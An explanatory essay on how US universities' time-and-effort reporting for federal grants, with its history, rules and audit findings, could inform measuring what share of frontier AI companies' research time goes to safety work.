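# Lessons from university time-and-effort reporting for measuring how much of AI researchers' time goes to safety

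## What effort reporting is and why it bears on AI companies' safety claims

Time-and-effort reporting is how US universities document what share of their researchers' paid work goes to each research grant, to teaching and to other duties. Federal agencies pay part of those researchers' salaries, and since the 1960s they have asked for evidence that the work matched the money. If a cancer grant pays a quarter of a professor's salary, about a quarter of the professor's work should go to that grant. The system has a mixed record. Universities' reports have often just repeated the budget, and inflated claims have led to settlements of up to tens of millions of dollars. Still, universities have decades of experience in quantifying how researchers split their time, and people now want a similar figure from frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable AI models, for how much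 of their research time goes to safety.

AI companies describe themselves as committed to safety. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Two weeks earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations had complained in a letter to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow their own safety commitments. These groups are lobbying for binding rules and mandatory audits, but their complaint looks right when applied to research time. Outsiders can count a company's job titles or its papers, but neither count gives a close estimate of how much time its researchers spend on safety.

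### Counting people and papers

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column from March, used job titles to estimate how many people at AI companies work on safety. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, gives the figures: about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Olson called the estimate rough. According to Mentat, the column didn't disclose a counting method or define a safety role. This is a serious gap, because alignment researchers, policy staff and the people who screen for abusive users do very different jobs. The number of safety staff also varies widely between companies, and Mentat cites reports of roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

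Another count, from 2025, covered the whole field and put it at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. (Two people at half time make one full-time equivalent.) The compiler found organizations with the help of an AI search tool, visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. The estimate for OpenAI was 15 technical people and 10 in governance, an eighth of Mentat's 200. The two figures date from some months apart, but hiring in that time can hardly explain so large a difference. The two counts almost certainly used different criteria for who does safety work.

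The count was given in full-time equivalents, but nobody had added up the fractions of researchers' weeks. The compiler conceded that it would leave out a researcher who splits the week between running standard benchmarks and developing new alignment methods. The count also included too much in some places. One Cambridge research center was listed at 25 full-time equivalents, though an employee there guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

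A headcount can miss as much safety work as it captures if other employees each spend even a little time on safety. Olson's count of 373 people leaves out roughly 10,600 colleagues. If those colleagues spent an average of 85 minutes of a 40-hour week on safety, they would add about 375 full-time equivalents and double the total. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the real average is 85 minutes or five, or how much of the 373 people's own time goes to launch deadlines and other work that has little to do with safety. The 11,000 employees also presumably include salespeople and accountants, so 3.4% is a share of the workforce rather than of research.

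Job advertisements are no substitute for effort reports. Epoch AI, a research group that analyzed AI companies' job postings, warns that postings show the roles a company wants to fill, not its current staff. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing, or brand new.

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke had a language model estimate, from the title alone, the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else, and counted it as safety if that probability was above 50%. Finke then fitted a regression to these yes-or-no labels to estimate a trend for each company. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The result surprised Finke because Anthropic has the strongest reputation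 for safety of the three.

The Anthropic result may well be an artifact of the method. A commenter under Finke's cross-post pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its alignment research on a separate blog, which the program had not read. Another commenter noted that the companies publish little of the research that makes their main models more capable but are freer with safety work, which raises the published safety share. DeepMind also publishes a lot of ordinary science unrelated to its chatbot models, which lowers its share. The method therefore has at least three biases, which don't all push the same way, and no one can estimate the size of any of them from public data.

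Finke acknowledged these faults and listed the worst one first, that every output counts as one unit. A post that took ten people a year counts the same as one that took one person a week. Weighting by number of authors, which Finke suggested for a later version, would help a little. But an author list does not show who spent half a year on the paper and who spent an afternoon on it, and whether a paper is credited to a company depends on the rule chosen. In a separate classification of papers from three large machine-learning conferences, Google DeepMind was the lead organization on 42 safety papers, but its name appeared on 107.

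### Why anyone wants a share

Interest in measuring safety's share of AI research comes largely from people who want to set a target for it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, and their colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that bigger models alone would not solve the safety problems, which needed dedicated research, and cited estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety.

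Their list of what the third should fund includes research on overseeing AI systems and on understanding their inner workings, tests for dangerous capabilities, and defenses against AI-enabled attacks, as well as methods for reducing bias. A company that used the whole list to define safety work would report a much higher figure than one that counted only work on keeping AI under human control. They also described a third as comparable to what the companies spend on capabilities. That can be true only if a good part of the budget goes to neither, and they did not say what that part was.

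Three years on, the one-third figure is still a recommendation. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites it as a call, alongside OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI over four years. That amount is fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total computing power shrinks as the company adds data centers.

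Newer proposals mostly follow OpenAI in counting compute (the computing power that AI work uses) instead of money. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum compute shares for safety research that outsiders can inspect. In a November forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety once their models reach a set score on an index of AI capability. ptd took the 25% from nuclear power, where safety accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost, but the analogy gives no particular reason to think AI needs the same fraction.

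Compute is an attractive measure because machines can meter it, and companies have already begun to publish figures. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute use (Constantin, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute, while OpenAI's is the extra compute used to monitor AI systems at work, so the two don't show that OpenAI does three times as much safety work.

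Even within a single company, safety's share depends a lot on which total is used. Gan's model starts from a company that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety is then 5% of all compute but 9% of research compute.

Measuring compute also doesn't show what a computation was for. Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. The person who ran the experiment usually has some idea of its purpose, which is one reason to ask about people's time. Another is that compute can be a poor measure of labor. A researcher who spends the week reading transcripts of a model's behavior uses almost no compute, while one large experiment can use a great deal in an afternoon.

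A company's safety share would answer the outsiders' question. This is the fraction of its research time that counts as safety work under a stated rule. Measuring it requires sorting the work into categories, and three are enough to start. Alignment work tries to make a model behave as its developers and users intend, for example by changing its training so that it stops flattering users with false answers. Evaluation work measures what a model can do or tends to do, for example by testing whether it can break into a company's network. Product work makes the model more useful to customers, such as by shortening a coding assistant's response time. Some tasks are joint work, meaning that they serve two or more of these categories. The same break-in test may inform a safety study and clear a product for launch.

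### Who pays, who reports and what they sign

At a university, the payer is typically a federal agency such as the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. The agency awards a grant to the university, which employs the professor and charges the grant for the part of the salary that matches the professor's work on it. Universities express that part as effort, the share of a person's total paid work that goes to one activity. Effort is always a percentage, not a number of hours. If a professor earns $120,000 a year and spends 25% effort on a grant, the university may charge the grant $30,000 for the year. That 25% is ten hours of a 40-hour week or fifteen hours of a 60-hour week, but the charge is the same.

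Periodically, often once a semester, the university produces an effort report for each researcher, showing how their effort was divided among activities. The percentages must add up to 100, so the report includes teaching and administration as well as grants. The researcher, or someone who knows their work well enough to answer for them, checks the report, corrects any errors, and signs it. By signing, they certify that the report reasonably reflects the work done. Nobody expects a professor to know whether the true figure was 25% or 27%.

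### A bill and a public claim

Universities do this paperwork to support what they bill the government. If the professor certifies 25% but the true figure is 10%, the government has overpaid by $18,000 for the year. It can calculate that sum and demand it back. If the claim was knowingly false, the government can seek a multiple of the sum under the False Claims Act, a US law that covers false claims for federal money.

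Now suppose an AI company announces that 25% of its research time goes to safety, and the truth is again 10%. The announcement may have misled job applicants, legislators and some customers, but none of them was billed for that time, and they usually have no right to see the company's records. A funder who paid the company for a specific piece of safety research, or an investor who relied on the figure, would be an exception. But for an ordinary safety claim, nobody has a direct financial reason to check.

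The 100% rule is also weaker at an AI company because no outside payer is involved. If a professor adds ten points of effort to one grant, those points have to come from another grant or from teaching, which somebody is also paying for. An AI company pays all of its researchers' salaries itself, so it can move ten points from the product column to the safety column without changing anyone's paycheck.

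A company that has promised no percentage has one advantage over a university, because it can publish a low figure. A university has usually told the agency in advance how much effort a researcher will give (the committed effort), so the expected figure is set before the work begins, and a report that departs from it makes trouble for everyone. Anthropic's 6% is far below a third, and a company that only wanted to look good would probably not have chosen it. A binding minimum of 25% would remove the freedom to report a low figure by giving the company a promised one to match.

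## How a researcher's work becomes a charge to a federal grant

A cancer professor who earns $120,000 a year might commit 25% of her effort to a project in a grant proposal, or $30,000 of her salary a year. Once the agency funds the project, the university has a figure for her work on it before she starts.

The university needs a figure that early because it pays her every month and can't wait until the semester ends to learn what she did. The University of Alaska Fairbanks sets out one such process in detail in its current rules, *Standards for Documentation of Personnel Expenses*. Payroll first divides a person's salary according to the work the university expects them to do. This division is called the payroll distribution. For this professor, it would charge $2,500 of her monthly $10,000 to the grant and the other $7,500 to the accounts that cover her teaching and other duties.

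Then a colleague falls ill and she takes over his lectures. Over four months, she spends about 20% of her effort on the grant instead of the planned 25%. The university has charged the grant $10,000 for those months but should have charged $8,000.

UAF looks for such differences after the fact, three times a year. The fall 2026 period runs from August 9 to December 26. The university will send out the forms on January 18, 2027, so employees will have to remember work they did as much as five months earlier. They will have two weeks to check and certify the forms. If someone misses the deadline, the form goes to a substitute, who must have direct knowledge of the work and gets one more week.

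If she notices that the 25% is wrong, she requests a correction and explains it. Her department's business office moves $2,000 from the grant to another account, which brings the final charge to $8,000. The system then issues a new form, and she certifies it. After that, the system locks the record, and only the university's grants office can reopen it.

Correcting the charge doesn't change the commitment, because the agency still expects 25%. UAF requires project leads to report significant changes in committed effort, so that the university can notify the agency or ask for its approval where the grant requires that. Committed effort can also exceed the share the agency pays for. If the agency pays for 15% and the university has agreed to cover another 10%, she still owes the project 25%, and the university needs equally good records for the 10% it covers.

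### What the federal rule requires

UAF's process exists to satisfy the Uniform Guidance, the common rulebook for federal grants, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes. Its standards for salary records are in Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, at 2 CFR 200.430(g). The basic requirement is that salary charges be based on records that accurately reflect the work performed, according to the August 2026 text in the government's online edition, eCFR's *Compensation—personal services*.

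A university must back those records with internal controls, which are checks built into its own procedures. At UAF, for instance, the professor can request a change to her percentages, but the business office has to process it. The controls must give reasonable assurance that the charges are right, a lower standard than proof.

The records must also cover all the work for which the university pays the person, and the total can't exceed 100%. The professor's lectures have to be in the same record as her research, even though the cancer agency pays nothing toward them, because otherwise nobody could tell what the 25% is a percentage of.

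Budget estimates alone don't count as support for a charge. A university may use them in the meantime, as it did with the $2,500 a month, if they are reasonable approximations, it promptly records significant changes in the work, and it later reviews and adjusts the charges. Each university has wide latitude to define "significant" in its own written policy. With a threshold of ten percentage points, the professor's drop from 25% to 20% wouldn't require a prompt correction, though the university should still catch it in the later review.

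An AI company's staffing plan is an estimate of this kind. If a company announces that it has assigned a fifth of its researchers to safety, outsiders learn what it intended but not whether those researchers spent the spring helping with a launch instead.

The rule also lets universities ignore short-term fluctuations, such as a month or two, if the division of salary is reasonable over a longer period. Suppose the professor gives the grant 10% of her effort in September, when courses start, and 40% in October. A flat charge of 25% is wrong in both months, but the two-month total of $5,000 is right. AI research probably fluctuates at least as much, with a rush before each release. Anthropic's 6% covered a single week, so it is weak evidence about the whole year.

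OMB recognizes in the rule that teaching, research, service and administration are often "inextricably intermingled" at a university, so it doesn't require a precise assessment. For example, when the professor helps a doctoral student analyze data from the cancer project, she is teaching and doing research at the same time. UAF cites this passage when it tells employees that a reasonable estimate is enough.

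The concession is sensible at a university, but adopting it without limits would be risky for an AI company. Joint work may take up a large part of a researcher's week, and the company could count all of that time as safety work and call the result a reasonable estimate.

Percentages are enough for salaried professors, but the university must also record the number of hours worked each day by staff who qualify for overtime under federal labor law, such as many lab technicians. The rules also allow alternatives to individual records. State, local and tribal governments may use sampling with approval, and agencies may accept plans based on documented outcomes and milestones.

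The federal rule does not require the professor's signature. The *Guide to Office of Management and Budget Uniform Guidance*, from the Council on Governmental Relations (2015), an association of research universities, explains that universities may keep effort reports and certification forms but no longer have to. It quotes OMB's reasoning that such procedures "alone may be ineffective in assuring full accountability", which is why the rule emphasizes internal controls. UAF is one of the universities that still certify.

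This freedom depends on the quality of the records. A university whose records meet the standards does not have to give the government further documentation for salaried staff, but if the records fall short, the government may require personnel activity reports with certifications, or equivalent documents. A university that drops its forms therefore needs other records that would satisfy an auditor.

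### The 2026 proposal

OMB has proposed to rewrite much of the Uniform Guidance, but it would not change paragraph (g). According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), OMB and 41 other agencies issued the proposal on May 29. It mostly concerns political control over grants. Senior appointees would check applications against the administration's priorities, and agencies could end a grant whenever they judged that doing so was in their interest.

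In section 200.430, the Office of Management and Budget (2026) would change only paragraph (h), on nonprofits, and the opening words of paragraph (i), on universities. It would replace "guidance" with "policy" in both, which fits its aim of giving the whole rulebook the force of regulation. The new paragraph (i) refers to itself as paragraph (h), apparently by mistake.

Another part of the proposal could still disturb effort records by letting an agency suspend a grant for up to 90 days. The university generally couldn't charge the grant for commitments it made during the suspension. The professor would have to move her 25% to other work, and the university might have to find another account for her salary. Ninety days is also longer than the rule's example of unevenness that a university can ignore, which is a month or two.

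OMB planned to finish the rule by October 1, but Congress blocked it in a stopgap funding law. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and that President Trump signed it on September 2. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from an association of biologists that opposes the rule, identifies the blocking provision as Section 157. The provision bars OMB from issuing or finalizing the rule, or a substantially similar one, through December 11, 2026.

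Individual agencies can still change their own policies. The National Science Foundation had planned to align its grant rules with the proposal but dropped the plan in November, as van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. According to AIBS, other agencies are still adopting parts of the proposal.

The next funding law will determine whether the block lasts past December 11. Quinn (2026), in *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule, Even if Not in Bills*, reported in mid-November that none of the Senate committee's full-year bills would extend it, but the committee's chair, Susan Collins, and Senate Democrats want to extend it in another stopgap. By November 30, Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, thought a stopgap looked most likely. On December 3, senators from both parties were optimistic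 about a funding deal but had not yet produced its text, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers hopeful about avoiding gov't shutdown before Dec 11 deadline*.

### Why the total has to be fixed

Effort is the fraction of a researcher's total working hours spent on a grant, so an error in the total can distort it as much as an error in the grant hours. If the professor works 60 hours a week and spends 15 of them on the grant, her effort on it is 25%. The next year she teaches an extra course and works 70 hours a week, still with 15 on the grant. Her effort falls to 21.4%, and the most the university can charge for the year falls from $30,000 to about $25,700. To get back to 25% without working longer, she would have to move two and a half hours a week from her other work to the grant.

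Her salary is still $120,000 and now covers more hours, so each hour costs a seventh less. The agency is paying for a share of her working year, so it pays less for the same fifteen hours, which can look unfair to the university.

Now suppose she spends the extra ten hours consulting for a drug company, which pays her separately. She still works 70 hours a week, but her effort on the grant stays at 25% because the consulting is outside the total. The total is the work covered by her institutional base salary, the annual pay for her university appointment. That work includes research, teaching and administration, so ten more hours of teaching would lower the grant's share.

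The eCFR requires universities that pay faculty extra for work beyond the base salary to define in writing what work the base salary covers, specifically enough to determine conclusively when someone has gone beyond it. Universities can leave minor extra-paid jobs out of the record if their written policy allows it, and the Council on Governmental Relations mentions 1% as a possible cutoff. If a university has no adequate policy on consulting, the government may require it to divide professors' effort between university work and outside work.

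An AI company with salaried researchers also needs a total number of hours to divide by. Its researchers usually don't clock in, and their salaries don't change when they work late, so the company can't get a reliable count from payroll. Assuming a standard 40-hour week would overstate the safety share of anyone who works longer. A researcher who does 15 hours of safety work would be recorded at 37.5% in both a 60-hour week and a 70-hour week before a launch, although the real shares are 25% and 21.4%. The assumption would hide this drop before a launch, which outsiders would especially want to know about.

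The company also has to decide how to combine its researchers' effort percentages. If one researcher spends a 40-hour week entirely on safety and another spends a 60-hour week entirely on product, their average effort on safety is 50%, but safety took only 40% of the hours. Universities in effect weight people by pay, since they charge each grant a share of salary, which could give a third figure. Averaging the percentages is probably the most practical choice for a company that doesn't record hours, as long as it discloses the method.

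### When the shares add up to more than 100 percent

A limit of 100% works only if one record covers all of a person's paid work. Suppose the professor had three grants and the university kept a separate record for each, each showing 40% of her time. Each record would look reasonable, but the university would collect $144,000 from the agencies for a $120,000 salary, with no time left for teaching. UAF's form prevents this by listing all her paid activities together and requiring them to total 100%.

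If an AI company made the same mistake, its safety figure would be wrong, though no agency would overpay. Suppose the company asks each project's lead what share of one researcher's time the project got. The alignment lead answers 50%, the evaluation lead 40% and the product lead 40%, which adds up to 130%. If the company counts alignment and evaluation as safety work and doesn't look at the product lead's answer, it will report that the researcher spends 90% of their time on safety. It could also give regulators the 90% figure for safety and investors the 40% figure for product, and neither would see the conflict.

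Someone who added up the answers would know that something was wrong but not what. Perhaps the researcher worked 52 hours, with 20 on alignment, 16 on evaluation and 16 on product, and each lead divided the hours on their own project by a standard 40-hour week. Dividing by 52 instead lowers safety's share from 90% to 69%.

Two leads may instead have counted the same hours. The researcher might have spent 20 hours on alignment, 12 on break-in tests that served both the evaluation team and a product launch, 4 on other evaluation work and 4 on other product work, for a total of 40. The alignment, evaluation and product leads would again answer 50%, 40% and 40%, and this time each answer is correct on its own. Safety's share is 90% if the company counts the tests as safety work, 60% if it counts them as product work, and 75% if it splits them evenly.

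Scaling the three answers down until they total 100% gives 69% in both cases. That is correct for the long week, but it matches none of the three ways of counting the shared tests.

A single record for each researcher removes the first error by using all 52 hours as the total. Someone must still decide where the tests belong before the percentages can add up to 100. Universities have a similar problem with costs that serve two grants. Under the Office of Management and Budget's proposed wording, a university must split such a cost by benefit if it can work out the proportions without undue effort, and may otherwise use any reasonable basis that it documents. A company could adopt the same rule for joint work, although "reasonable" would need a tighter definition when the company gains from a higher safety figure.

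Percentages that add up to 100% can still be wrong. The professor's original payroll distribution, with 25% for the grant and 75% for everything else, also came to 100%, but it overcharged the grant by $2,000. The overcharge would have remained if she had signed the form without reading it.

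## How the certified figure came to repeat the budget

Since the 1960s, universities and the government have given researchers good reasons to sign inaccurate effort reports without reading them. They showed researchers the budgeted percentage and made it costly to report a lower one. Later reforms changed how often researchers signed, how much they reported and who signed, but the certified figure still usually came from the budget.

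### The Harvard form

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring effort reports in 1963. *Effort Reports*, an unsigned 1966 opinion piece in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, describes how the requirement spread. Universities offered effort reporting as a compromise in 1964 because they feared that the Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that later became OMB, would ask professors for something like time cards. Congress added a provision to an education spending bill in 1965, and by spring 1966 the requirement covered every researcher with a federal grant.

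Harvard's researchers had to report their effort every month on a form with two columns. The university filled in the first, "committed effort", with the share of the researcher's salary that the government paid or that Harvard had agreed to cover. The researcher filled in the second, "actual effort", knowing that if this number was lower than the first, a later audit could force the university to pay back part of the grant.

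According to the Crimson, nobody at Harvard even pretended that researchers were supposed to fill in the forms honestly. The newspaper wanted the requirement abolished, and it didn't count how often the certified figures matched the budgeted ones. But frequent matches would be unsurprising if researchers weren't expected to report their time honestly.

Suppose the cancer professor had been given this form, with 25% already printed on it. She thinks she spent about 20% of the month on her grant, though she would believe anything from 15% to 25%. If she copies the 25%, she is finished in a second and nobody will ask about it. If she writes 20%, the university may have to return $500 of that month's salary, and someone will probably want an explanation. Writing 30% gains her nothing, because the grant's budget is fixed. So she copies the 25%, and she isn't exactly lying, since she finds that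 figure believable. After a year the university has twelve signed reports that all show 25%, and an auditor can't tell whether she estimated her time or copied the budget.

The printed number and the penalty would each lead some people to certify the budgeted figure, even without the other. Busy people would copy the printed number because it's the easiest answer. A professor worried about repayment could look up what she had promised and write that if the form didn't show it.

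### From the 1968 review to the 1982 revision

Scientists hated the forms, and in early 1968 the government sent three officials to find out why. Jamison reported in *Fight to Remove Effort Reporting Shows Progress*, another Crimson article, that they came from the Bureau of the Budget, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the government's accounting office, and that they visited 21 universities. Richard Leahy, who led the opposition at Harvard, called the accounting petty and the coverage arbitrary, because scientists on federal grants had to file reports while those on contracts didn't. But he conceded that anyone who takes government money has to account for it somehow. The Bureau of the Budget relaxed the requirement for professors that year.

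Fuller reporting came back in 1979, mostly because of overhead. Besides salaries, universities charge grants for a share of what they spend on buildings, libraries and administration. To work out that share, they need to know how faculty divide their time among research, teaching and administration. Congress's spending committees had complained that overhead rates were spiraling, and wanted clearer rules. McIntyre (1979), then OMB's director, gave this history in a letter to a senator who had asked for a delay. OMB had received almost 300 comments on its draft and more than 60 inquiries from members of Congress, but it went ahead. It revised Circular A-21, which governed what universities could charge to federal grants until the Uniform Guidance replaced it.

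Professors with federal grants now had to account for their teaching and other duties too, and many objected. The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane criticized the rule in "Total Reporting for Scientific Work", published in *Science* in 1980. In a letter on Senate Judiciary Committee (1980) stationery, Senator Birch Bayh told OMB that, according to experts, researchers couldn't make the judgments the rule required with any precision. *Federal funding of basic research* (1981), a *Science* article on red tape, reported that scientists and administrators felt the government's demands were diverting money and effort from research. In 1982 Yale became the first university to turn down a federal grant over the rule, after the project's senior researcher refused to sign an effort report.

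The protesters were right that effort can't be divided precisely, because teaching and research overlap. But an imprecise figure can still be useful if it is based on the work done. The cancer professor copied an exact-looking 25%, which gave the government no new information. If she had written "about 20%" on a blank form, the government would have learned something, even with an error of five points either way.

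OMB responded to the protests by proposing to require less documentation. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Supports Grant Rule Changes* describes the proposal, which led to the 1982 revision. Universities would no longer have to use personnel activity reports, researchers would document only their work on federal grants, and most of the record keeping would move from scientists to administrators. Harvard's financial officers liked the proposal.

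The revised circular gave universities a choice of methods, including plan confirmation, which made the budget the official starting point. The university charged salaries according to its plan and recorded any significant changes. At least once a year, someone signed a statement that the charges were reasonable in relation to the work. Nobody had to report how a researcher had divided their time unless they noticed that the plan was wrong.

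The National Research Council's *Report of the Workshop on the Effort Reporting Requirements* (1984) came out of a meeting devoted to Circular A-21, and universities were still asking OMB to change the same section in 2011.

By then even the ordinary effort report worked much like plan confirmation. At George Mason University in Virginia in 2010, administrators entered each employee's planned percentages in the payroll system, and at the end of the semester the system printed them for researchers to confirm by signing. Harvard's form had at least included a blank column for the researcher to fill in.

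### The universities ask to stop

In January 2011 the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and universities that tests ways to cut research paperwork, proposed replacing effort reports with a simpler procedure called payroll certification. Four universities began testing it that year. In July, the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR) went further and asked OMB to end the expectation of effort reporting for everyone by October.

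COGR's *Recommendations to Reduce Cost and Burden Associated with OMB Circular A-21* (2011) argued that effort reports duplicated universities' payroll records, which already showed who had been paid from which grant and logged every correction. Universities had still spent millions of dollars on separate effort-reporting systems, which often averaged salaries using formulas that were hard to explain to faculty. Most of these systems weren't connected directly to payroll, so staff had to make corrections by hand, and the two records could disagree.

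COGR also thought the government should look at results. It suggested that a project's lead attach a payroll list to the scientific progress report, with a statement that the salaries were reasonable for the work done. The funder could then see both whose salaries it had paid and what the work had produced. This is sensible if the funder mainly wants good research, but it can't replace a measure of time, because a good result may have taken a tenth of someone's year or half of it.

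In November COGR sent OMB a more detailed plan, Kennedy's *A-21 Task Force Document on Effort Reporting Requirement* (2011). Universities would train their staff, check that nobody was paid more than 100% of base salary without approval, review charges with project leads, and run reports to catch errors. These controls are useful, but the plan also proposed that once administrators had entered a project's staff in the payroll system, the division of their salaries should normally count as valid until the project lead changed it.

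This would have turned the old habit into a principle. Payroll records are excellent evidence of where the money went, but they can't show that the work went elsewhere unless somebody enters a change. COGR also wanted to delete the requirement for independent internal evaluations of the system because it considered the requirement vague and redundant. Without those evaluations, a university would have had one fewer way to discover that its project leads never entered changes.

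### Payroll certification, step by step

The University of California, Riverside was one of the four test sites. *The University of California at Riverside's Pilot Payroll Certification System* (2017) describes the university's procedure. It is an audit by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH.

Suppose the cancer professor leads a project there with a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral students. She works out a budget with an analyst in her department. When NIH awards the grant, the accounting office opens an account for it, and a department administrator enters the budgeted salaries in the payroll system, which then charges them to the grant automatically. The professor can check the charges on a website each month, but at the time of the audit she wasn't required to.

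At the end of the grant's budget year, she gets an automatic email with a link to a list of everyone paid from the grant. The list shows the amount charged for each person, any adjustments, and the share of the person's salary that the amount represents. If she agrees, she signs an electronic statement that the salaries were appropriate and reasonable in relation to the work performed on the project. That one signature covers all four people for the year. Riverside's old system of quarterly effort reports would have required sixteen forms for the same team.

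UC Riverside (2016) estimated that it had issued about 4,000 payroll certifications across the campus in a little over five years, instead of the about 24,000 effort reports it would otherwise have issued.

The new procedure changed what the signer had to know. Unlike an effort report, a payroll certification covers one project and everyone paid from it. The professor can therefore judge what the postdoctoral researcher did for her, but may not know what he did for anyone else.

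### What the auditors found

At OMB's request, the inspectors general of NSF and HHS audited all four universities. They had planned to take the same approach everywhere but reached very different conclusions.

Auditors from the HHS Office of Inspector General could not assess payroll certification at the University of California, Irvine, because the university's accounting records didn't match its financial reports to the government. *The University of California at Irvine's Pilot Payroll Certification System* (2014) puts the difference at $3.8 million on awards totaling $491 million, or less than 1%. The university replied that it had recorded these expenses but not claimed them. The auditors couldn't confirm this, and they had no reliable list of salary payments from which to draw a sample. The audit is therefore not evidence for or against payroll certification, even though the office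 closed its recommendations as implemented in March 2022.

The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Labor Effort Reporting under the Federal Demonstration Project's Pilot Payroll Certification Program* (2015) examined 180 salary transactions at George Mason from before and after the change. It found problems with 21, and in 19 of those a project lead had certified the payroll late. Of the 60 payroll certifications in the sample, 11 were late, by an average of 224 days, while none of the 30 effort reports was late. One lead signed more than two years after the period ended.

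As a safeguard in George Mason's new system, department staff were also supposed to compare the charges to each grant with the supporting documents every two months, but they had done this correctly in only 2 of the 14 cases the auditors checked. University policy also called for moving salaries off a grant if the certification was too late, but the auditors found no case where this had happened. They concluded that the problem was the university's failure to follow its own rules rather than the system's design. In later slides, the NSF Office of Inspector General said that it would normally have questioned $1.1 million of George Mason's charges. NSF upheld both of the audit's findings in its *Resolution of NSF OIG Audit Report No. 15-1-017* (2015).

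Michigan Technological University had the opposite experience. Its old system had required about 7,000 effort certifications a year, which the university partly blamed for delays. *Labor Effort Reporting under the Federal Demonstration Partnership's Pilot Payroll Certification* (NSF Office of Inspector General, 2015) found faults in 6 of 68 transactions from the effort-reporting period, five with late reports and one with no signed report. It found faults in 2 of 112 from the payroll certification period, where staff had changed salary distributions based on emails or handwritten notes instead of the proper forms. No payroll certification was late or unsigned. The auditors concluded that the university's system generally provided accountability.

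These counts don't show which method is more accurate. The auditors oversampled risky payments, such as charges to expired grants, so 21 out of 180 isn't George Mason's overall error rate. More importantly, most of the faults were in the paperwork. Whether a certification was on time doesn't show whether its figure is correct or just repeats the budget.

Most people paid from NSF grants at these two universities also charged their full salary in a pay period to a single NSF project (78% at George Mason and 73% at Michigan Tech). If a doctoral student works on only one project, the planned 100% is probably about right. Researchers on NIH grants more often combine several projects with teaching or patient care, so their planned percentages could more easily be wrong.

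Riverside's audit, which covered NIH grants, was the harshest. The auditors estimated that the university had put $11.7 million of about $17.2 million in salaries at risk, meaning that they couldn't verify the charges, not that the money had been misspent. Some of the problem came from the old system. The auditors faulted 83 of its transactions because its effort reports grouped everything outside sponsored projects as "all other activities".

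The HHS Office of Inspector General's most important finding about payroll certification was that Riverside's budget estimates became final charges by default. Department staff entered the estimates, payroll charged them, and, in the auditors' words, "if estimates were not changed, they became actuals." The auditors saw no evidence that anyone had ever changed them, apart from transfers of costs between accounts. Project leads said that changes were difficult to make and in some cases not allowed. One lead told the auditors that he reviewed his monthly reports carefully, while another didn't bother much with them.

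Riverside disagreed with almost all of the recommendations. It said that departments reviewed their accounts, that salary adjustments did occur, and that Circular A-21 accepted estimates because nobody could separate teaching from research precisely. The auditors accepted the last point but wrote that the university had given them no example of a salary adjustment made because of a normal change in someone's work. This seriously weakens Riverside's case, because over two years of research some people surely moved between projects or taught more than planned, and an accurate record would reflect some of those changes.

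### The case for individual records

The auditors wanted to keep a record of each person's full allocation, and their best examples came from Riverside's old effort reports. In one, a department chair whose salary normally came from the state faced a furlough, an unpaid period California had imposed to save money. To avoid losing pay, the chair charged more salary to an NIH grant. University policy allowed this if the chair also did more work on the grant, but the effort report showed no increase. The auditors compared the percentage in the report with the payroll charge and disallowed the cost.

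In the other example, a faculty member used a university policy that let professors "buy out" of teaching a course if outside money covered that part of their salary. The university charged the NIH grant for the released time but couldn't produce an effort report showing more work on the grant. The auditors said they could not have identified either charge under payroll certification, because they would have had only a dollar amount to examine. A professor might reasonably earn $30,000 or $40,000 from a grant. To tell which is right, an auditor needs to know how much of the professor's work the grant was meant to pay for.

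Both examples depended on the effort report differing from the payroll record. If the chair had raised the reported percentage to match the extra salary, comparing the two would have revealed nothing. An individual record is therefore a useful check only if the person filling it in doesn't just copy the payroll figure.

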